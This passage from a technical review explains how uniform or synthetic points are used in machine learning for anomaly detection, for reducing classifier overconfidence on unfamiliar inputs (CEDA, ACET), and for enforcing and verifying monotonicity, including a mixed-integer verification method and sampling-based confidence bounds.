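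They compared methods by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real anomalies, and the AUPR averages precision as the cut-off is loosened to catch more of them. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of anomalies in the test data. Deep SVDD, one of the competing methods, is a neural network that maps normal data into a small sphere and flags whatever falls outside.

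| Attack | Random guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Sipple's detector | Isolation Forest | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.907 | 0.753 | 0.942 | 0.860 |
| Probe | 0.197 | 0.937 | 0.286 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.389 | 0.109 | 0.398 | 0.515 |

Isolation Forest, which uses no artificial points, did better than the new detector on three of the four attacks. Zhou and colleagues' detector had better results on Kitsune, a newer dataset with 115 features and seven kinds of attack, where it came first on three. On fuzzing, which bombards a system with malformed data, it scored 0.582, compared with at most 0.360 for the other methods and 0.348 for random guessing. It was well behind a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on two other attacks.

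Sipple's detector did worse than random guessing on two kinds of attack in NSL-KDD. Zhou and colleagues point to two differences from their own detector. Sipple's uses 30 uniform points per normal example, and it draws fractional values for features that can only be 0 or 1. They tested each change in their own detector. With 30 uniform points per normal example, the AUPR for probes fell from 0.937 to 0.733, and the other three scores fell too. Fractional values lowered the score for probes to 0.811 but raised the score for remote access from 0.389 to 0.442 (their table of variants swaps the column headings for remote access and privilege escalation).

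The level-set argument doesn't explain why adding more uniform points hurts performance, because the ideal ranking is the same however many are used. The problem probably arises in training. Almost all uniform points with 119 features are very easy to recognise, and a network trained mostly on easy points may learn little about the edge of the normal data. Drawing fractional values for 0-or-1 features makes this worse, because any fraction identifies a point as artificial.

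### Adding uniform points to known anomalies

Sometimes a practitioner has examples of one kind of anomaly and wants to detect other kinds. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* by adding uniform points to the known anomalies.

A classifier trained only on normal data and known anomalies may accept inputs that are rare among both. For example, a detector trained on healthy people and patients with high blood pressure will accept a dangerously low reading as normal, because such a reading is rare among healthy people but even rarer among the known patients. Suppose normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution centred at 5 and known anomalies follow one centred at 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. At a reading of 1, the normal density is about 15 million times the anomaly density, so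 the classifier assigns a probability of almost 1 to the reading being normal. If half of the anomalies are uniform points instead, the anomaly density there is at least 0.05. The ratio falls to about 0.003, and the classifier rejects the reading.

Their other reason concerns the function the network has to learn, which is the average label at each input, with 1 for normal and −1 for anomalous. If normal data and known anomalies occupy neighbouring areas without overlap, this function jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, so any continuous function, including any standard network, is wrong by at least 1 somewhere. Adding uniform points removes the jump if the densities of the normal data and the known anomalies are both continuous.

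Suppose the density of normal inputs falls in a straight line from 0.4 at x = 0 to zero at x = 5. The density of known anomalies rises in a straight line from zero at x = 5 to 0.4 at x = 10. If half of the anomalies are uniform points, and normal examples and anomalies are equally common, the average label declines smoothly from 0.52 at x = 3 to 0.23 at x = 4 and −1 at x = 5. It crosses zero at about x = 4.4, so the classifier now rejects the 1.6% of normal inputs above that point.

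This second reason seems weaker to me. A classifier only needs the right sign, and in this example the continuous function 5 − x has the right sign everywhere. Their proof fails when the target has a jump, but that doesn't mean a network would classify badly.

### The convergence theorem and the number of features

With a continuous target, Lau and colleagues prove that a suitable network's classification error approaches the lowest possible error. Apart from constants and logarithms, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as

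n_min^(−α(k + 1) / (d + α(k + 2))).

Here n_min is the smallest of the numbers of normal examples, known anomalies and uniform points, d is the number of features, and α measures the smoothness of the target. The exponent k is larger if fewer inputs lie near the border between the classes. The rate matches the best that any method can guarantee under these assumptions. Zhou and colleagues prove the same rate without known anomalies.

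The theorem holds for any number of features, d, but d appears in the exponent. With α = k = 1, halving the bound takes about 6 times as many examples for 2 features and about 2 × 10^18 times as many for the 119 features of NSL-KDD. Zhou and colleagues' version also requires a minimum amount of data, which grows as e^d and exceeds 10^51 points for 119 features. The theorem therefore can't explain the results on NSL-KDD. Its bound also doesn't improve when the data vary in only a few directions, and it assumes that the normal data have a density over the region, which is false if one feature is an exact function of others.

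Both papers use the theorem to choose the number of uniform points. Zhou and colleagues recommend one per normal example, and Lau and colleagues recommend one per real example, whether normal or anomalous. The rate depends only on the smallest of the sample sizes, so using more uniform points than normal examples cannot improve it. When there are few known anomalies, the theorem requires only as many uniform points as known anomalies. Lau and colleagues chose the larger number for practical reasons and tested it on NSL-KDD. The table gives the AUPR when privilege escalation was the only kind of attack in training.

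| Uniform points per real example | Denial of service | Probe | Remote access | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.298 |

Without uniform points, the classifier did worse than random guessing on denial-of-service attacks and probes. Adding one uniform point per thousand real examples produced most of the improvement. That is too few points to cover a region with 119 features, so the network probably learned something simple from them, such as that high values in many features at once are abnormal. The score on the known attack fell steadily as more uniform points diluted the real examples of it.

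Zhou and colleagues' detector, which was trained without any attacks, scored higher on denial of service (0.907) and probes (0.937) than any row of this table, but lower on remote access (0.389). The networks also differed in other ways, but training on known anomalies may have made the classifier better at detecting one kind of attack at the expense of others.

### Results on five benchmarks

Besides NSL-KDD, Lau and colleagues used two medical datasets (Thyroid and Arrhythmia), photographs of manufactured objects (MVTec) and harmful texts (AdvBench). Pretrained networks turned each photograph into 1,024 features and each text into 384. For each dataset, Lau and colleagues trained models on normal data and one kind of anomaly, both with and without uniform points, and tested them mainly on the other kinds.

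Uniform points improved an ordinary classifier on 19 of the 24 unknown kinds of anomaly and on 5 of the 7 known ones. On Thyroid, the AUPR for the unknown condition rose from 0.565 to 0.817 and varied much less between runs, but on Arrhythmia it fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.846. More than half of the 24 unknown kinds come from MVTec, so the total is limited evidence about the other four datasets.

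They also added uniform points to four existing detectors. The two closest to an ordinary classifier usually improved, one on 16 of the 24 unknown kinds and the other on 19, with 3 ties each. The other two, ABC and DeepSAD, build on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs. ABC improved on 18 unknown kinds, but 14 of them were from MVTec, and DeepSAD improved on only 9. Both got worse on 5 of the 7 known kinds.

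### Why classifiers are confident far from their data

A network that sorts inputs into several classes has no class for unfamiliar inputs. It turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and its confidence is the largest probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

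The theorem covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of pieces and is linear on each one. Multiplying an input by an ever larger number α eventually moves it into a piece that it never leaves. From then on, every class's output changes linearly with α, and the lead of the class with the steepest slope grows without limit. If there are two classes and their outputs differ by 0.5α, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

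The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes on any piece, which is almost always true of a trained network. Hein and colleagues add that rescaling the outputs afterwards cannot solve the problem. The theorem assumes that input values are unbounded, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits. But those limits make it possible to draw synthetic inputs from the whole region and train the network to make low-confidence predictions there.

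### An even spread over the classes

Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

ordinary loss + λ × average of log(highest class probability) at noise inputs.

The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. With three classes, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give log 0.8 = −0.22, and an even spread gives log(1/3) = −1.10. With λ set to 1, half of each training batch was noise.

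CEDA has a density threshold too. Let p and q be the densities of the training data and the noise at an input x, and let λ be the weight on the noise term. If the correct class at x is certain and a fully flexible network gives it the highest probability, c, then x contributes (λq − p) log c to the loss. This is minimized by full confidence where p exceeds λq, and by equal probabilities for all classes where p is smaller. Hein and colleagues expect no conflict between the two terms for images, because noise almost never resembles an image.

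Only half of the noise images started as uniform random pixels. The rest were training images with their pixels shuffled. All of the images were then blurred and their contrast stretched, which produced larger light and dark patches. The table shows the average confidence, in percent, of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network that spread its confidence evenly across the classes would score 10%.

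| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

CEDA eliminated the overconfidence on noise, greatly reduced it on house numbers, and left it unchanged on photographs of other objects. The classification error stayed at 8.87%. Testing on noise alone would have made CEDA look like a perfect solution, even though the network was as confident as before on the unfamiliar images most like its training data.

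### Searching around the noise

CEDA also failed on inputs close to the noise. Hein and colleagues raised the network's confidence from 10% to 98.5% by changing each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had expected this, because enforcing low confidence over the whole noise distribution might take too many random samples.

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) starts from each noise image, searches within 0.3 per pixel for the version with the highest confidence, and trains the network to assign it low confidence. The search takes 40 steps, so by a rough count each training step needs about 20 times as much computation as with CEDA. MOD-Adv similarly moves uniform points towards inputs on which the ensemble's members agree, but it takes only one step.

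The extra computation reduced average confidence on altered noise to 11.2%, and classification error was slightly lower, at 8.44%. With the other three training sets, confidence on altered noise also fell from 100% to between 1% and 16%. The benefit on real unfamiliar images was much smaller. When the familiar images were handwritten digits, average confidence on handwritten letters was 82% with ordinary training, 79% with CEDA and 75% with ACET.

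A long search is safe for images because changing each pixel by 0.3 does not turn noise into a photograph. It would be risky with few features. With two features, the search around a central point covers 36% of the region and would often end among the training data, where the network should be confident.

Neither method controls the network outside the region. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the typical factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both.

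### Other sources of unfamiliar images

Besides noise, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) also lists separate datasets and generative models as sources of inputs for this kind of training. At about the same time as CEDA, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed a similar scheme that used large collections of real images. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it requires fewer assumptions about which inputs will occur, but they did not test the two against each other.

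Cinquin and Bamler's experiments come close to such a test, although their Bayesian networks had to match a prior at the chosen points instead of spreading probability evenly over the classes. Real images usually, but not always, gave better detection than points that were half uniform noise. Liao and colleagues' results with synthesized outliers also depended on the kind of unfamiliar image.

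## Enforcing and checking a property across the whole region

MOD and the anomaly detectors have the wrong training target at any uniform point that lands among the training data. A requirement that is true of every input avoids this problem. For example, a lender may not know how likely an applicant is to default, but may be sure that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, should never raise the predicted risk. Uniform points can be used to enforce or check this requirement across the whole region, even though the correct outputs are unknown.

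### Penalising slopes of the wrong sign

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature while holding the others fixed never lowers the prediction. For a differentiable model, this means the partial derivative with respect to that feature is not negative anywhere in the bounded region. If the prediction should fall as the feature rises, the same definition applies after reversing the feature's sign.

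Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, train a network by minimising

ordinary loss + gamma × average of Σ_j max(0, −∂f/∂x_j)²,

where the sum runs over the monotone features and the average over uniform draws from the box. A point where two such features have derivatives of 0.3 and −0.2 contributes 0.04. Each training step estimates the average from 1,024 new draws. If the true function is monotone, its penalty is zero, so the penalty doesn't conflict with an accurate fit in the way that MOD's reward does.

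Liu and colleagues expect the draws to cover the box well over thousands of steps, but coverage depends on the number of features. Ten thousand steps produce about 10 million draws. Their smallest tabular dataset has 13 features, and cutting each feature's range in half divides the box into 8,192 parts, with about 1,250 draws in each. Another dataset has 276 features, so the same cuts give about 10^83 parts, and nearly all of them stay empty.

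A single feature is easy to cover. *GC-ART* (2026) learns a curve that adjusts the brightness of images, and penalises any fall between neighbouring points on a grid of 32 evenly spaced points. According to the paper, this does not guarantee a monotone curve, because the curve could still dip and recover between two grid points. With 32 values per feature, a grid over 13 features would need about 4 × 10^19 points.

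Liu and colleagues found that their penalty always left the smallest derivative slightly below zero. The square in the formula can explain this, because it makes the penalty on a tiny violation almost nothing. Suppose a model has one slope, s, and noise in the data puts the best fit at s = −0.1, so that the ordinary loss is (s + 0.1)². Adding gamma × s² for negative slopes moves the best slope to −0.1/(1 + gamma), which is −0.009 at gamma = 10 and −0.0001 at gamma = 1,000, but never zero.

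They solved the problem with a small positive constant, b. Their printed formula, max(b, −∂f/∂x_j)², would allow slopes down to −b, so they presumably meant max(0, b − ∂f/∂x_j)², which penalizes any slope below b. With b = 0.01 and gamma = 10, the best slope in the example is exactly zero.

### Verifying every point

Training with the penalty does not prove that a network is monotone, so Liu and colleagues do not rely on it alone. They give an example from COMPAS, the 13-feature dataset of criminal records for 6,172 people arrested in Florida. The predicted risk of reoffending should rise with four counts of earlier offences. They trained a network with a monotonicity penalty and examined its predictions for one person. When they varied each count separately, the predicted risk rose with the count. But a combination of lower counts gave the same person a higher risk. Plots of one feature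 at a time can miss such cases because they check only a few lines through the region.

They solve this by computing the smallest derivative anywhere in the box. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the derivative at any input is a sum of fixed numbers, one for each unit that is switched on there. The task is therefore to find the lowest sum among the combinations of switched-on units that some input in the box can produce. This is a mixed integer linear program, a standard optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, and commercial solvers can handle it.

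For example, take one feature between 0 and 1 and the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 201 ReLU(x − 0.9) + 201 ReLU(x − 0.901).

The network's slope is 1 almost everywhere, but between 0.9 and 0.901 only the first two units are on and the slope is 1 − 201 = −200. A solver finds this strip no matter how narrow it is, while a sample of 1,024 uniform points misses it 36% of the time.

The full procedure trains the network with gamma = 1 and runs the solver. If the smallest derivative is negative, it multiplies gamma by 10 and trains again, repeating until verification succeeds. With a very large gamma, training sometimes failed until the step size was reduced.

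Verification took less than 4 seconds for networks with 100 hidden units on a computer with 48 cores. The time can grow very quickly with the number of units, and Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical for a problem with 1,000 binary variables, for example. An exact solution often isn't necessary, because solvers also produce a lower bound on the smallest derivative. If that bound is zero or more, the network is monotone.

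For deeper networks, the method splits the layers into pairs and verifies each pair separately, since a composition of monotone functions is monotone. Every pair must pass, so the training penalty applies to each one. This rules out some monotone networks, such as those in which two pairs each reverse the order and together restore it.

They compared the verified networks with six other methods that guarantee monotonicity, averaging over three runs. The table shows the best competitor on each dataset. XGBoost uses decision trees, and a deep lattice network is built from components that are monotone by design.

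| Dataset | Features | Monotone features | Verified network | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (accuracy) | 13 | 4 | 68.8% | 68.5% (XGBoost) |
| Blog comments (RMSE) | 276 | 8 | 0.158 | 0.161 (deep lattice network) |
| Loan defaults (accuracy) | 28 | 5 | 65.2% | 65.1% (deep lattice network and one other) |
| Chest X-rays (accuracy) | 4 and an image | 2 | 66.3% | 65.4% (deep lattice network) |

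The verified networks were the most accurate on all four datasets, but by small margins. On the X-rays, their lead came from also training the part of the network that processes the image, which Liu and colleagues say the other methods can't do. When the researchers left that part fixed, accuracy fell to 62.3%, the lowest of all the methods. They didn't report results for an unconstrained network, so it is unclear how monotonicity affected accuracy.

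### Bond prices and the meaning of a zero penalty

A catastrophe bond repays its investors only if losses from disasters stay below a set threshold. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, proves that in a standard model the price never rises with the frequency of catastrophes or the initial interest rate, and never falls as the threshold rises. Computing prices by simulation is slow, so Seow trains a network to approximate them and defines a penalty for slopes of the wrong sign in these three inputs. The penalty is an average over a distribution, such as the uniform distribution, that gives some probability to every part of the input region.

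Seow claims that a zero penalty guarantees no violations anywhere. He or she argues that if a continuous derivative has the wrong sign at one point, it also has the wrong sign in a small neighbourhood, which has positive probability, so the average penalty must be positive. This is correct, and it also works for ReLU networks, even though their derivatives jump. Each derivative is constant on pieces of the region, so a violation inside a piece covers the whole piece.

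But the argument concerns the exact average, which sampling can only estimate. In the earlier example, the exact average of the unsquared violation is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, yet 36% of samples with 1,024 points give an estimate of exactly zero. Training would probably still correct this strip, because it draws thousands of samples. All of those samples would probably miss a strip a million times narrower.

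Seow also proves that as the penalty weights go to infinity, the lowest penalised loss approaches the lowest loss of any monotone model. The proof again uses the exact average and assumes that training finds the best model. At a finite weight the best model may still violate the requirement, but because Seow's penalty isn't squared, a large enough finite weight can remove the violation. In the example with one slope, any weight of at least 0.2 makes the best slope exactly zero.

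Seow left training with the penalty to future work. Instead, the paper extracts a short formula from an ordinary trained network and plots its prices against each of the three inputs for a few values of the others. The formula's curves all go in the right direction, while the original network's curves have small wiggles. The same kind of plot did not reveal the violation in COMPAS. Some of Seow's plots also hold the threshold at $5 billion, below the training range of $7 billion to $13 billion. The formula has only five inputs and takes almost no time to compute, so checking its slopes at a million uniform points would be easy.

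### Learned games

Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, use unlabelled points for a different kind of monotonicity. In their games, each of several agents chooses a decision to minimise its own cost, which also depends on the others' decisions. Let x be the list of all decisions, and let F(x) list the slopes of each agent's cost with respect to its own decision. The game is monotone with constant μ if

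(x − y) · (F(x) − F(y)) ≥ μ ‖x − y‖²

for all x and y. If μ is positive, the game has exactly one equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing its decision alone. Many algorithms for finding equilibria also need monotonicity in order to converge.

Bemporad and Tatarenko learn the cost functions from examples and penalise violations at extra points where they have no measured costs. They suggest drawing these points from the smallest box around the training samples. They state that this gives no guarantee, because the result depends on the penalty weight and on how thoroughly the points cover the box.

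They tested three penalties on a game with two agents, using 2,000 examples and μ set to 0.2. The first penalty compares pairs of points, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of points. It used only 50 extra points, while the other two used 2,000. The second applies when the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of slopes falls below μ, the minimum required everywhere. The third pushes this matrix towards one that meets the requirement. A fourth model has a form that guarantees monotonicity without a penalty. The table gives the smallest eigenvalue at the test points and the smallest found by searching the whole box.

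| Method | Smallest at test points | Smallest found in the box | Variance in costs explained | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise penalty | 0.066 | 0.022 | 99.99% | 0.004 |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 0.115 | 0.091 | 99.98% | 0.005 |
| Matrix penalty | 0.511 | 0.486 | 96.75% | 0.053 |
| Monotone by construction | 0.309 | 0.274 | 98.78% | 0.042 |

For every model, the search found a lower value than the test points did. For the pairwise penalty, the search's value was a third as large. The search may still have missed the true minimum, since it stopped after at most 2,000 evaluations.

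The first two models fell short of 0.2, partly because the requirement was too strict. The true game's formula gives a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.15 in this box, so an accurate model had to violate the requirement somewhere. The two models that met it fitted the costs less well. Requiring 0.2 still left a margin above zero, and all the values found were positive. Bemporad and Tatarenko warn that with μ = 0, the penalties may produce games that aren't monotone. The margin serves the same purpose as Liu and colleagues' constant b.

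### Random points, training points and averages of the two

Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, compared monotonicity penalties at random points, at training inputs, and at weighted averages of the two, which they call mixup. Unlike drawing some points from each source, mixup also fills the space between the random points and the training inputs.

They use a sphere to explain why this is needed. With 50 features, 99.5% of points drawn uniformly from a sphere lie more than 0.9 of the radius from the centre. Multiplying each point by a random number between 0 and 1, which averages it with the centre, reduces that share to about 8%.

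In their main synthetic test, they generated between 100 and 500 features from independent random numbers, using three numbers for every ten features. Each feature was a weighted sum of these numbers, with random positive weights. The output was a sum of functions of single features, and it was increasing in a fifth of the features. A shifted test set used partly different weights. They measured the share of points at which a trained model violated monotonicity, averaged over 20 runs. In the caption of their table, they call this the share of monotonic points, but they also write that lower is better. All values below are percentages.

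| Features | Random penalty: random points | Random penalty: test points | Training penalty: random points | Training penalty: test points | Mixup penalty: random points | Mixup penalty: test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 4.62 | 4.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 11.36 | 9.67 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 19.90 | 9.25 | 5.57 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

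Without a penalty, at least 90% of points violated monotonicity, and every penalty greatly reduced violations. But the penalties on random points and on training inputs each worked best on the kind of points they used. With 500 features, a practitioner who checked the model trained with the random-point penalty at random points would have found 2 violations in 10,000, although one in five test points violated the requirement. Only the mixup penalty kept the violation rate below 0.5% on both random and test points. The choice of penalty hardly affected prediction error on familiar data.

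Monteiro and colleagues generated the data using only positive weights, so the features tend to rise and fall together, and any two have a correlation of about 0.75. This helps explain the gap, because independent random draws almost never have most of their features high at once. Mixup reaches such inputs because it starts from actual data points. The data are artificial, though, and features in real data may be less correlated.

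### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a practitioner draws n new uniform points after training and finds no violations. If the model violates the requirement on a share v of the region, the probability of finding none is (1 − v)^n. This probability falls to 5% when v is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The violating share is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,024 draws the limit is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million draws.

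This limit doesn't depend on the number of features or on the network's size or smoothness, but it does require points that played no part in training or choosing the model. Retraining until a sample contains no violations also weakens it. If ten models in a row each have a violating share right at the limit, the probability that at least one passes is 40%.

The limit applies to the region as a whole, and the density-ratio bound shows that it may be much weaker for the inputs that occur. If P_out is uniform on 1% of the region, it is 100 times as dense there as the uniform distribution over the whole region, so after 1,024 clean draws the violation rate under P_out could still be about 29%. Limiting that rate to 1% takes about 30,000 clean draws from the whole region. If future inputs fill the central cube of side 0.5 from the earlier example, the same 1% limit takes about 300 million clean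 draws with 20 features. The bound gives no limit for Monteiro and colleagues' test set, because with 500 features the data lie in a 150-dimensional subspace, which has no volume in the full space.

Sampling directly from the part of the region that matters is far more efficient, since 300 draws without a violation are enough to bound the violation rate there at 1%. Held-out training inputs and any other groups of inputs the practitioner expects are worth checking separately, because a sample without violations supports a conclusion only about the distribution it came from.

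Violations in a small share of inputs can also affect many comparisons. In the network with the narrow strip, only 0.1% of inputs have a negative slope, but the prediction falls by 0.2 across the strip. When two inputs are drawn at random, the larger one has about a 3% chance of getting the lower prediction. An applicant would care about this comparison rather than the slope at a single point. To estimate the rate directly, one can draw pairs of inputs that differ only in the monotone features and compare their predictions.

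Verification avoids these sampling limits because it covers every point in the box. If it succeeds, the violation rate is zero for every P_out confined to the box. However, it takes much more computation than sampling and works only for models that a solver can handle, whereas sampling needs only predictions or slopes at individual points. Verification also covers inputs that can't occur, so a network may fail because of a violation where the heating setpoint is above the cooling setpoint. Increasing gamma to remove that violation may reduce accuracy for no benefit. The practitioner can avoid this by giving the solver a constraint that the heating setpoint can't exceed the cooling setpoint.
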